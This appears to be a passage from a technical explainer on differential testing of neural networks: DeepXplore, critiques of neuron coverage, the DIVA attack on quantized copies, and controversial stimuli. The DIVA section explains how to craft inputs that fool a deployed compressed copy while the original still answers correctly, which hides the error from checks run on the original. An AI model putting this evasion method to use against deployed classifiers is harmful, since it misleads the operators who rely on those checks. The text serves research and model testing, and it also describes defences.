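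DeepXplore's inputs activated 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial examples made with Goodfellow's method. DeepXplore could also reach full coverage, taking from 7 seconds for a digit network to over 3 minutes for an Android detector. For the image networks, full coverage excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons were very hard to activate.

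### Using the differences to repair a network

Pei and colleagues also retrained the three digit-recognition networks for five epochs with 100 of DeepXplore's inputs added to the training data. Each input got the label that most of the networks gave it, with no human labelling. Average accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than it did with 100 random or adversarial images.

The upper figure, a lead of 3 points, is hard to reconcile with the networks' initial accuracy of 98.3% to 99.0% on test digits. A lead that large is possible only if the other network ended at 97% or below, which would mean that retraining had made it worse, or if the experiment began with less accurate copies. In either case, the gain is weak evidence of how retraining would affect a well-trained network.

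A second experiment looked for corrupted training data. The researchers relabelled 30% of the 9s in a training set as 1s, trained one network on these labels and another on the correct ones, and searched for images that the network with correct labels classified as 9 and the other classified as 1. The training images most similar to these included 95.6% of the mislabelled ones. In this setup the user knows which network to trust, so a disagreement indicates a fault in the other. Anyone with the correct labels could compare the two sets of labels directly, so the method would help mainly when someone else has supplied a trustworthy network without its training data.

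### Which network is wrong?

A disagreement doesn't show which network is wrong, and the usual remedy is a vote. McKeeman suggested scoring compilers by how often they lost the vote, and leaving the losers' developers to "fix the bugs or prove the majority wrong". Developers can prove the majority wrong because C has a written standard. A vote can also be close. *The problem with differential testing* (2013), from the makers of the C analysis tool Frama-C, describes a program on which C implementations split 3–3. Frama-C wasn't counted in that vote, but its verdict would have made it 4–3 for the correct reading.

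DeepXplore's majority vote is weaker evidence than a vote among compilers, because the search largely determines the result. It starts with an image that three networks all assign to class c, then alters the image to change one network's prediction while keeping the other two at c. The majority label is therefore almost always c, whatever the altered image shows. Treating that label as correct assumes that the alteration didn't change the image's true class. Ordinary adversarial attacks rely on the same assumption, but a small ε makes it plausible by limiting the change.

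The assumption fails in practice. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran DeepXplore and a related tool and found that many of the resulting road images were completely white but kept their original steering labels. The lighting rule allows this because it restricts how pixels change but not how much, so an image can go all the way to pure white or black. A disagreement between two networks about how to steer on a white image doesn't reveal an error in either. Capping the change in brightness would remove most such cases, and a person could remove the rest, though that would require some of the manual work the method is meant to save.

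The majority can also be wrong before the search begins. If all three networks classify a badly written 4 as a 9, the search may push one of them to the right answer, and the majority vote would then label the image a 9.

### Errors that every network shares

Differential testing cannot detect a mistake that all the networks make. Pei and colleagues acknowledged this but thought such shared mistakes were rare in practice, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. If errors were independent, three classifiers that are each wrong 1.5% of the time would all be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

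Software engineers had also assumed that separately written versions of a program would fail independently, and hoped to build reliable systems by running several versions and taking a vote. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program, written at two universities from a single specification (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). The versions were individually extremely reliable, according to Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, 1990), but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The engineer Jack Ganssle reports that each version ran a million tests, and quotes the conclusion that the data rule out independence at the 99% confidence level.

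There is less reason to expect independent errors from networks than from programmers. DeepXplore's three networks for each dataset were trained on the same data, and the three digit networks also belong to one family of designs.

*The problem with differential testing* is mainly about programs that every compiler gets wrong, for instance because each compiler rounds the result of a multiplication twice.

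The differences DeepXplore finds are still useful. McKeeman presented differential testing as a way to find faults that ordinary tests miss, not as a replacement for those tests, and a developer can fix a real fault without knowing how many others remain hidden. But finding few differences is not evidence that the networks are right.

### Does neuron coverage help?

In DeepXplore's experiments, adversarial examples activated barely more neurons than random test images did. Adversarial examples are chosen to cause errors, while well-trained networks get nearly all ordinary test images right, so neuron coverage is unlikely to be a good guide to where errors lie.

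The main evidence for the coverage term came from running the digit search with and without it. Pei and colleagues measured the diversity of the resulting images by adding up the pixel changes between each image and its seed, then averaging the totals.

| Run | Diversity, without and with | Coverage, without and with | Differences, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9, 283.3 | 69.4%, 70.6% | 871, 776 |
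| 2 | 194.6, 253.2 | 66.7%, 67.8% | 789, 680 |
| 3 | 170.8, 182.7 | 68.9%, 70.2% | 734, 658 |

DeepXplore concludes that even a small rise in coverage makes the tests much more diverse, measuring diversity by an image's distance from its seed. But these searches could only change the lighting, so that distance is roughly the change in brightness times the number of pixels. The coverage term produced brighter or darker images, and it's doubtful that this is the kind of variety a tester would want.

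Harel-Canada and colleagues carried out the most thorough test of the idea. They added a term to PGD and to the Carlini–Wagner attack that evens out the activity within a layer, which activates inactive neurons. Using eight networks and various settings, they generated 2,095 sets of 100 images. They tested whether sets with higher coverage caused more errors, looked more natural, and led to a more even spread of predicted classes. For each question they computed 64 correlations across different networks, attacks and coverage thresholds. For naturalness, they left out the digit networks and used two measures of how realistic the images look.

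| Property | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

One cause of the uneven predictions is that some classes activate more neurons than others. Starting from 30 correctly classified images of each digit, the researchers raised coverage by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of the images as 8s, the class that initially had the highest coverage.

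As the weight on the coverage term grew from zero to 100,000, the attack's average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Part of that fall is bound to happen whenever a search pursues a second goal at the expense of the first. The result counts against using coverage as an objective, as DeepXplore does, but it doesn't show that a set of tests with high coverage is bad in itself. Harel-Canada and colleagues also warn against making coverage the goal of a search, though they don't call it useless. When they examined inputs from DeepXplore itself, they again found no strong positive correlation between coverage and any of the three properties.

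They also question the reasoning behind the measure. Many neurons respond to a mixture of things, such as cats, foxes and cars, so activating one doesn't mean that a test has exercised a particular feature. Even if every neuron detected a single feature, full coverage could leave many combinations of features untested. Suppose one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture with both gives 100% coverage, even though the network hasn't been tested on a stop sign on an empty road.

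Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the adversarial search that produced the inputs. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment in which retraining on tests with higher coverage didn't make networks correspondingly better, and a coverage-driven search was less effective than PGD.

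*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen proposed replacements for neuron coverage. NLC, one of the most prominent, drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and two more inputs with outputs of 5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. NLC's designers had avoided this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The original neuron coverage doesn't have this fault, because a neuron stays covered once a test has activated it.

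In *Antidote or Placebo?* (October 2026), Ren, Song and colleagues reported similar problems with coverage on transformer language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless noise did. But coverage rose with the variety of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations by one measure and 30 of 33 by another, so it may still be useful for checking that a set of tests isn't too uniform.

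DeepXplore can search for differences between models without its coverage term. Setting λ₂ to zero removes that term, and in the three runs on digits, the search then found 12% to 16% more differences.

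## The DIVA attack on compressed networks

DeepXplore's search took longer when the networks were more alike, and compression produces very similar pairs. A network trained on powerful servers is often too large for a phone or a camera, so developers put a smaller copy on the device and keep the original for testing and debugging. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) introduced DIVA (differential evasive attack), which makes the copy misclassify an image that the original still classifies correctly. An operator who checks the image on the original will see a correct result. Developers can use the same kind of search to test how faithfully a copy reproduces the original.

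### Equal accuracy, different answers

Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, commonly replacing 32-bit floating-point values with 8-bit integers. If a layer's weights run from −1 to 1, the integers from −127 to 127 represent values about 0.008 apart, so a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.299. Each rounding error is small, but the output depends on many of them. Quantization-aware training reduces their effect by imitating the rounding during training, so that the weights adapt to it. Pruning compresses a network by setting its least important weights to zero.

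Hao and colleagues quantized three ImageNet classifiers to 8 bits and compared the copies with the originals on about 30,000 images.

| Network | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Only the original right | Only the copy right | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.1% | 70.1% | 1,510 | 925 | 8.1% |
| MobileNet | 69.1% | 67.4% | 1,199 | 677 | 6.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 73.5% | 71.0% | 1,567 | 816 | 7.9% |

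ResNet50 lost only two points of accuracy because most of the changes cancelled out. The last column also leaves out images to which both networks gave wrong but different labels, so the labels differ more often than the column shows. For pruned copies, the share was 17.1% to 33.5%.

On easier data, an ordinary test set contains very few images on which a network and its compressed copy disagree. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, list a small digit classifier that disagreed with its 8-bit copy on 9 of 10,000 test images. The count for a CIFAR-10 network was 62.

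### Why an attack on one network often fools both

As a baseline, Hao and colleagues used the obvious way to separate the networks, which is to run PGD on the copy and hope that the original isn't fooled. PGD fooled the quantized copies on more than 98% of the images, but it fooled the copy and left the original correct on only 30.2% to 50.9%. On most of the others, the attack also fooled the original.

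Attacks transfer less often between networks that differ more. *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020) ran an existing black-box attack, Tremba, on one ImageNet classifier and gave the resulting inputs to another. VGG16 and VGG19, two closely related designs, disagreed in 45% to 49% of cases, while all other pairs disagreed in 66% to 91%.

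Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, explain transfer by the angle between the two networks' input gradients. Let f and g be the probabilities that the networks give to the correct class. A small step against the gradient of f lowers f, and its effect on g is roughly

g(x − ε∇f) ≈ g(x) − ε · ‖∇f‖ · ‖∇g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients. If they point the same way, the step lowers both probabilities. If they are perpendicular, g hardly changes, and if they are opposite, g rises. Perpendicular gradients don't protect a pair from an attacker who knows both networks, because a step along the average of the two gradients lowers both probabilities, each at half the usual rate.

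To test this, Adam and colleagues trained pairs of small MNIST networks with an extra loss term that controlled the angle. The table shows how often adversarial examples made with an iterated attack on one network also fooled the other.

| Gradients | Transfer in each direction |
|---|---|
| No control (average cosine 0.21) | 27%, 31% |
| Trained to be parallel | 72%, 74% |
| Trained to be perpendicular | 12%, 13% |
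| Trained to be opposite (about −0.9) | 44%, 49% |

The last row contradicts the formula. Adam and colleagues suggest that the gradients weren't quite opposite, or that the attack went past a peak in the other network's confidence to where that confidence falls again. They also used a very large budget of 1.0, and a linear estimate is unreliable that far from the image.

Gradient length also matters. A sign step discards the length of ∇f, but its effect on g still depends on the length of ∇g, so a network with small gradients is hard to fool with examples made on another network. In one test, the gradients of two networks had lengths 0.1 and 7. Examples made on the network with small gradients fooled the other 77% of the time, but only 14% of those made on the other network fooled it.

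The evidence on quantized networks conflicts. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2019) found that adversarial examples transfer very poorly between full-precision and quantized networks, and gave misaligned gradients as one reason. *David and Goliath* (2024) reports a cosine of 0 between the gradients of 32-bit networks and those of their 8-bit and 16-bit versions on two image tasks. The gradients could be perpendicular, but common software also returns 0 when one of them has vanished.

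The conflict is probably due in part to how each team made its copies. Hao's team started from the original's weights and trained for only two more epochs, so the copy stayed close to the original. Bernhard's team quantized during training, in some cases down to one bit per weight.

A low cosine doesn't rule out transfer either. *TriQDef* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2026) studied adversarial patches, small areas of an image that an attacker may fill with any pattern. The cosine between full-precision gradients and those of 2-bit to 5-bit networks was only 0.05 or 0.06. Yet one type of patch, made on a full-precision network, fooled that network 86% of the time and a 2-bit version 73% of the time.

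They argue that the gradients keep the same edges and textures, with a similarity of about 0.81 on a measure that compares histograms of edge directions. But histogram entries are never negative, so even unrelated images would score well above zero. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) found higher cosine similarities for patches than for PGD, but at 2 bits the values were close, at 0.10 and 0.08. A simpler explanation is that a patch can change its pixels by any amount, so even a weak effect on the other network may be enough.

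### The loss

DIVA's attacker raises

L(x) = p_orig(x)[y] − c · p_copy(x)[y]

where each p is the probability a network gives to the correct label y, and c sets the weight on fooling the copy. The rest is PGD. With Π for the projection back into the budget, the two updates are

PGD on the copy: x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇loss_copy))

DIVA: x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇p_orig − c∇p_copy))

Cross-entropy is −log p_copy, so its derivatives have the opposite sign to those of p_copy. PGD on the copy therefore takes the same steps that DIVA would take without its first term, and a very large c turns DIVA into PGD.

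Suppose an image has three pixels, the original's gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the copy's is (0.4, −0.3, 0.3). The cosine between them is 0.91. With c = 1 and a step of 0.1, the linear estimates are:

| Attack | Step | Change in p_orig | Change in p_copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the copy | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| DIVA | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | +0.02 | −0.02 |

PGD lowers the copy's confidence five times as fast as DIVA does, but it also lowers the original's. The two steps differ only at the first pixel, and the original is more sensitive to that pixel than the copy is.

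DIVA's objective is close to DeepXplore's without the coverage term, except that DIVA's attacker chooses in advance which network should fail. DIVA also keeps perturbations within an ordinary budget, so it remains reasonable to treat the seed's label as the correct label for the perturbed input.

### How well DIVA separates the networks

Hao and colleagues attacked 3,000 ImageNet images that the networks under test classified correctly. They used a perturbation budget of 8/255 and up to 20 steps of 1/255, without a random start. An attack counted as a success only if the compressed copy misclassified the image while the original network still classified it correctly. The ranges cover the three quantized networks.

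| Attack | Weights the attacker has | Success |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the copy | Copy | 30.2–50.9% |
| DIVA | Both | 92.3–97.0% |
| DIVA with a substitute original | Copy | 71.1–96.2% |
| DIVA with two substitutes | Neither | 30.3–77.2% |

To build a substitute for the original, they trained a full-precision network to imitate the copy's outputs on 12,811 images that weren't used to fine-tune the target networks. The substitute is useful in practice because anyone can buy a phone and extract the copy, while the original usually stays on a server.

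DIVA fooled the copies on 95.1% to 97.0% of images, only 1.7 to 3.6 percentage points below PGD, but it was 1.9 to 4.2 times as likely as PGD to leave the original unaffected. The 4.2 comes from a stricter test, in which the copy's answer must not be among the original's five most likely classes. On the ordinary test, the figures in the table imply a ratio of at most about 3.2.

PGD is an easy baseline to beat because it doesn't use the original model. Two variants did no better than plain PGD: adding momentum averaged 39.4%, and using the Carlini–Wagner objective averaged 25.5%. All three attacks work within a fixed perturbation budget. A minimum-distance attack that stopped just past the copy's decision boundary might have left the original correct more often, but Hao and colleagues didn't report one.

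DIVA increased the average difference between the two models' confidence in the correct class from 7.9 percentage points on unaltered images to between 56.6 and 72.4 points. After one attack, the copy classified a pineapple as a cairn with 79.2% confidence, while the original still classified it as a pineapple with 76.1% confidence.

On pruned copies, DIVA succeeded at least 97.8% of the time. PGD's success rate was much closer to DIVA's on these copies, probably because pruning had already moved them further from the originals. A face recogniser for 150 people was 99.4% accurate before quantization and 99.0% accurate after, but DIVA made the two versions disagree on 98% of images. The quantized version ran as a true 8-bit model on a phone-type processor.

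Adversarially training the original model considerably narrowed the gap between the two attacks. On a PGD-trained ResNet50 and its quantized copy, PGD succeeded on 10.5% of images and DIVA with c = 5 on 12.8%. DIVA did better with c = 1.5, but fooled the copy somewhat less often. Much of the agreement between the models came from both being wrong, though, since the copy's accuracy under PGD was only 22.6%.

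### When the copy's gradients vanish

An integer weight has no derivative. Tian and colleagues show that PyTorch, a machine-learning library, raises an error if code requests the gradient of an integer input, and phone software such as TensorFlow Lite returns only a model's outputs. Hao's team instead took gradients from the version of the model used in quantization-aware training, which simulates rounding in floating-point arithmetic and ignores it on the backward pass.

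A network can also have gradients that are useless to an attacker. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, tested networks whose weights are all −1 or 1. One such network kept 26.98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255, while its full-precision counterpart fell to zero. But attacking the binary network with adversarial examples made on the full-precision one worked better than running PGD on the binary network itself, which is a sign of gradient masking.

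One cause is the same as in distilled networks, where very large logits made the gradient vanish. The remedy is similar too. They multiply the logits by a constant β before the softmax, and the input gradient becomes

(p(β) − y) · βJ

where p(β) is the list of class probabilities after rescaling, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the pixels. A small β restores the first factor but shrinks the second, so β has to balance them. One of their methods sets β to 1 divided by the average singular value of J, which measures how strongly the network stretches a small change of input. It then lowers β if necessary to keep the correct class's probability at 99% or less. The other tries a range of values and keeps the one for which the gradient changes fastest as the image changes.

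With either method, PGD cut the binary network's accuracy from 26.98% to zero. On a larger network with binary weights and activations, accuracy fell from 78.01% to 0.02% or less. Gupta and Ajanthan saw no such gradient masking in binary ImageNet networks, which usually keep their first and last layers in full precision. DIVA's high success rates suggest that Hao's 8-bit copies also had usable gradients.

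DIVA could fail badly on a copy with saturated outputs, because its loss uses probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct logit leads by 2 in the original and by 20 in the copy. The derivative of the probability with respect to the lead is about 0.1 for the original and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the copy. The search would follow the original's gradient alone and raise the original's confidence, which is already high. It would probably find no disagreement, and a developer might conclude that the copy was faithful. Dividing the copy's logits by 10 raises its derivative to about 0.01. The tester should still judge success by the labels.

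### Searching without gradients

Some testers don't use gradients. In *DiffChaser*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) reasoned that two nearly identical networks can disagree only in the narrow strip between their decision boundaries, so a search should look for inputs close to a boundary. DiffChaser starts with 1,000 noisy versions of a seed image and scores each by the gap between a network's two largest logits, where smaller is better. It then mixes pixels from the best images, changes some pixels at random and repeats. It needs the logits of at least one network and the final labels of both.

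Xie and colleagues tested DiffChaser and DeepXplore on 100 seeds per pair of models, with two minutes for each seed. When they had reduced the precision of at least half of the weights from 32 bits to 16, DiffChaser succeeded on every seed. When they had reduced only 1% of the weights, it succeeded on 82% to 95%. DeepXplore never succeeded on more than 21%. This doesn't show that gradients work poorly in general, since DeepXplore also restricts the type of change, and DIVA does well with gradients.

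DiffChaser also found disagreements between original networks and versions converted without quantization, which should behave the same. It found them for 4% to 18% of seeds with TensorFlow Lite and for 85% to 100% with CoreML, Apple's equivalent. Xie and colleagues suspect that the cause is implementation faults or differences in floating-point arithmetic between platforms.

Matos Júnior and colleagues' own method, DAEGEN, needs even less access: only each network's top label and its probability. It sets one randomly chosen pixel to a random value, queries both networks, and keeps the change if it raises

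|f₁(x′) − f₂(x′)| − c · ‖x′ − x‖

which rewards a difference between the outputs and penalises distance from the seed x. On pairs drawn from five ImageNet classifiers, DAEGEN succeeded 99.2% of the time. Tremba and another attack on single networks, Simba, managed 76.9% and 73.1%. DAEGEN used about 950 queries per image, roughly twice as many as they did. Its changes to MNIST digits had an average L2 norm of 6.7, equivalent to turning 45 pixels from black to white, so they were easy to see.

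The two success rates aren't comparable. Matos Júnior and colleagues tested DAEGEN on networks with different designs, which makes disagreement much easier to find, and they didn't test it on compressed copies.

Tian and colleagues did test such copies, with a method called DFLARE. It makes one change at a time and favours the types of change that have tended to raise its score. The score measures the difference between the two networks' outputs, whereas DiffChaser's measures closeness to a decision boundary, one network at a time. On 21 pairs of originals and compressed copies, DFLARE succeeded on every seed and needed an average of 25 queries, against 3,643 for DiffChaser. DiffChaser's success rate dropped to around 20% on ImageNet. These results suggest that measuring the difference directly works better than searching near a boundary.

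### What a developer can do with the inputs

If a search succeeds on nearly every seed, the effort it needs is a better guide than its success rate to which of several copies is most faithful. On one digit network, DiffChaser took 3,160 seconds over 100 seeds when 1% of the weights had lost precision and 1,203 seconds when all of them had. Tian and colleagues recommend DFLARE for choosing between copies whose accuracies are almost equal. Disagreements that appear after conversion alone suggest a fault in the conversion software, which a developer can check before changing the compression settings.

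Tian and colleagues also used the inputs to train a single extra layer that takes the copy's probabilities and predicts the label the original would give. This layer removed up to 48.48% of the disagreements.

This kind of repair makes the copy match the original more closely, but it doesn't always make the copy more accurate. Hao and colleagues found that, among ordinary images that only one network got right, the copy was correct on more than a third. Training it to match the original on those images would teach it the original's mistakes, so a developer who has true labels should use them.

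Comparing the two networks' outputs would also expose a DIVA attack, because the attack works by making their confidence differ widely. Adam and colleagues propose running two networks side by side and flagging any input that produces such a difference. But a company may have thousands of adapted versions in use, and Hao and colleagues point out that running a suspicious image through all of them would be slow and expensive.

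## Controversial stimuli for comparing vision models with people

Some scientists use neural networks as theories of human vision and need to know which network is the better theory. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) searched for images that two networks confidently assign to different classes, then asked people what they saw. On every such image, people's answers count against at least one of the networks.

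Ordinary test images are of little use for comparing vision models with people. Eight of the nine digit classifiers in the study had error rates below 1.5%, so they nearly always agreed with each other and with people. High accuracy also doesn't show that a network classifies images the way people do. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that tells pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. Its labels would match people's labels, even though people don't use camera traces to recognize animals.

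### The score

Take two models, A and B, and two classes, a and b. The simplest score for an image x is

c(x) = min{ p_A(a), p_B(b) }

where p_A(a) is the probability that model A gives to class a. The score is high only if A is confident of a and B is confident of b.

This works for a softmax classifier, in which a high probability for one class leaves little for the others. But people can see two digits in an image, or none. Golan and colleagues therefore gave every class its own probability between 0 and 1, with no requirement that they add up to 1. A model could then report both classes at 90%, so the full score has four terms:

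c(x) = min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

The two new terms require each model to give the other model's target class a low probability. Suppose the target class is 7 for model A and 3 for model B. A gives 7 a probability of 0.95 and 3 a probability of 0.10, while B gives 3 a probability of 0.80 and 7 a probability of 0.30. The four terms are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and the score is the smallest of them, 0.70. If the search lowers B's probability for 7 to 0.15, the last term rises to 0.85 and the score to 0.80. If both models gave 7 a probability of 0.95, the last term would be 0.05 and the score could be no higher.

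DeepXplore and DIVA add their terms together, so a large gain on one network can make up for no gain on the other. A minimum doesn't allow this, but it is awkward to climb, because only the smallest term has any effect on the gradient. The search therefore raises a smooth version computed from the logits:

−log Σᵢ exp(−α lᵢ)

The four lᵢ are the logits behind the four terms, with the sign reversed for the classes that a model should reject. In the example, the smallest term gets about half the weight in the gradient when α is 1 and over 99% when α is 10. Golan and colleagues ran the search with α at 1, then 10, then 100.

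They describe the score as a shortcut. Ideally, an experimenter would choose the image whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about which model is right, but for large vision networks this would require strong assumptions. A review that Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte published in August 2026 connects the two approaches, according to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026).

### Starting from noise

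The search doesn't rely on the label of a seed image, so it has no perturbation budget. It starts from random pixels and may return any valid image.

When the search starts from noise, any recognisable shape in the result must come from the models. If it started from a handwritten 3, people might see a 3 only because it was there at the beginning. Starting from noise also makes it easy to spot gradient masking, which would look like robustness in an ordinary attack. If a network's gradients are useless, the search can't turn noise into an image that the network confidently classifies as a digit, so it ends with a low score.

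One of the digit models runs an optimisation whenever it classifies an image, so Golan and colleagues couldn't get its gradient by backpropagation. For all the digit models, they estimated the gradient by raising and lowering each pixel's brightness and comparing the scores, which takes 1,568 evaluations for 784 pixels. They began with changes as large as the whole brightness range and gradually reduced them to 1/256 of it. Even where exact gradients were available, this slow method got stuck at low local maxima less often than using those gradients did. For CIFAR-10 they used backpropagation, which rarely got stuck.

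An image counted as controversial if its score reached 0.75. At that score, each model assigns a probability of at least 75% to its own class and at most 25% to the other model's class. If a search ended below 0.85, it restarted from new noise, up to five times. Some searches never reached 0.75. Success isn't guaranteed, because if two models assign exactly the same images to both classes, no controversial image exists for that pair of classes.

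A threshold like this is fair only if a probability of 0.75 means roughly the same thing in every model. Many networks are overconfident, and one with very large logits would pass 0.75 almost as soon as it crossed its decision boundary. Golan and colleagues therefore calibrated each model by multiplying its logits by one constant and adding another, which leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged. For the digit models, they chose the constants that minimized cross-entropy on test images. The CIFAR-10 models differed widely in accuracy, so for these they set the median probability to 0.9 for classes present in the image and 0.1 for absent classes. Both methods calibrate on natural images, so a model may still be overconfident on an image synthesized from noise.

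### From disagreement to error

Golan and colleagues treat an adversarial example as a disagreement between a model and an oracle. If two models disagree about an image, at least one of them must also disagree with the oracle, so a controversial image must be an adversarial example for at least one of the models. The reverse doesn't hold, because both models can misclassify an adversarial example in the same way.

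This argument holds even if an image grown from noise has no right answer or several, as long as the models give each class a separate probability. Suppose A assigns a high probability to 7 and a low one to 3, while B does the reverse. If the image contains neither digit, A is wrong about the 7 and B is wrong about the 3. If it contains both, A is wrong about the 3 and B is wrong about the 7.

The argument still holds, in a weaker form, when images are ambiguous. Suppose the right answer is a proportion, such as the share of people who see a 7. At the 0.75 threshold, the two models' probabilities for 7 differ by at least 0.5. Whatever the true share, their errors add up to at least 0.5, so at least one model is off by 0.25 or more. If half of people see a 7 and the models give 0.75 and 0.25, each is off by exactly 0.25.

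Two classifiers that must each name one class can disagree without either being wrong. If a picture shows a cat and a horse, "cat" and "horse" are both acceptable answers. The same goes for a picture that shows nothing recognisable, unless the task includes noticing this.

People also differ from one another, so model A might match one observer and model B another. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a set of ambiguous digits, produced by a similar search between models, for studying how people's perceptions vary.

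### Nine models of digit recognition

Nine models form 36 pairs. For the first experiment, Golan and colleagues chose 20 controversial images per pair, 720 in all, and added 100 ordinary MNIST digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in each image, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100%, and nobody received feedback. A model's result is the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over the 30 people.

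Most of the models were discriminative, meaning they learn only to map images to labels. A generative model learns what images of each class look like and chooses the class that best explains a given image. The analysis-by-synthesis model in the table does this with a separate network for each digit. The kernel density model compares an image's pixels with those of the training images, and the reconstruction model picks the digit that lets it reconstruct the image best.

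| Model | Controversial images | Ordinary digits | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis by synthesis (generative) | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.699 |
| Capsule network, by reconstruction | 0.566 | 0.912 | 0.643 |
| Kernel density (generative) | 0.621 | 0.675 | 0.632 |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 0.565 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
| Small convolutional network, also trained on non-digits | 0.498 | 0.918 | 0.592 |
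| Predictive coding network | 0.490 | 0.921 | 0.567 |
| Capsule network | 0.439 | 0.921 | 0.541 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 0.459 | 0.890 | 0.538 |
| Small convolutional network | 0.434 | 0.919 | 0.516 |

When the search set two ordinary discriminative models against each other, the resulting images usually looked meaningless to people, yet both models confidently classified them as digits, which counts against both. One network was trained on four non-digits for every digit, including letters and scrambled digits, and it still classified meaningless images as digits. When the search set a discriminative model against a generative one, people nearly always saw a clear digit, the same one the generative model chose. The search apparently had to produce a recognizable digit to get a confident classification from the generative model, but could get one from the discriminative model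 with a pattern that people couldn't read.

Golan and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the analysis-by-synthesis model's advantage. The advantage held over a set of ten discriminative networks, one per digit, and over classifiers that used features learned from photographs. It also held when the search started from real digits.

On ordinary digits, though, the same model did worse than every discriminative one. The ranking in the last column therefore depends on the mix of images, 88% of which were controversial. Golan and colleagues recalculated the results for other mixes and found that this model beats the discriminative ones only when controversial images make up the vast majority. A safer conclusion is that each kind of model captures something the other misses, since a correct theory of human digit recognition should do well on both kinds of image.

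All nine models were significantly below the lower bound of the noise ceiling, which estimates how well any model could do given that people's ratings differ. The lower bound is the correlation between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. The best model's overall correlation, 0.699, accounts for roughly half of the variance in a typical person's ratings.

### Small photographs

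The second experiment used seven CIFAR-10 models, 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary photographs. Golan and colleagues ran it twice, with new controversial images and 30 new people each time, and got nearly identical results.

The analysis-by-synthesis model reportedly doesn't work on photographs, so a hybrid called the joint energy model took its place. The hybrid is trained to label images correctly and to assign a high likelihood to realistic images.

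| Model | Controversial images | Ordinary photographs | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint energy model (hybrid) | 0.351 | 0.827 | 0.434 |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 0.340 | 0.696 | 0.387 |
| Adversarially trained, L2 | 0.337 | 0.622 | 0.373 |
| VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.302 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.208 | 0.812 | 0.274 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.162 | 0.795 | 0.268 |
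| Kernel density (generative) | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.114 |

The hybrid did best overall, and would have with most other mixes of images. But on controversial images alone, its lead over the two adversarially trained networks wasn't significant. The wide ResNet is the natural comparison because it has the same architecture as the hybrid but was trained without the generative part. Its correlation on controversial images was less than half the hybrid's. But unlike the ResNet, the hybrid also refines its input over 20 steps while classifying, so training may not explain the whole difference.

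All seven models again fell below the noise ceiling, by a wider margin than the digit results might suggest. A correlation of 0.434 accounts for less than a fifth of the variance.

The instructions to participants weaken the test. In pilot runs, some people rated every synthetic image at zero for every class. Golan and colleagues then told participants that each image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to rate anything that reminded them of a category at 25% or more, and offered a bonus for spotting hard cases. This discouraged people from answering that they saw nothing, which would have been the clearest evidence against both models.

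In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, a 2026 interview from the Zuckerman Institute, Kriegeskorte draws on this work to argue that human vision combines fast discriminative recognition with generative computation. The digit results fit this view, but the photograph results support it less well, because adversarial training, which has no generative part, did about as well on the controversial images.

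### Robust networks on larger photographs

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* applies the method to four robust ImageNet classifiers and tries to avoid meaningless images. The search doesn't adjust pixels. It adjusts 130 inputs to BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, and two of these inputs control the mixture of the two target classes. The results all contain object-like forms, so people have something to judge. The search lowers

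−log p_A(a) − log p_B(b)

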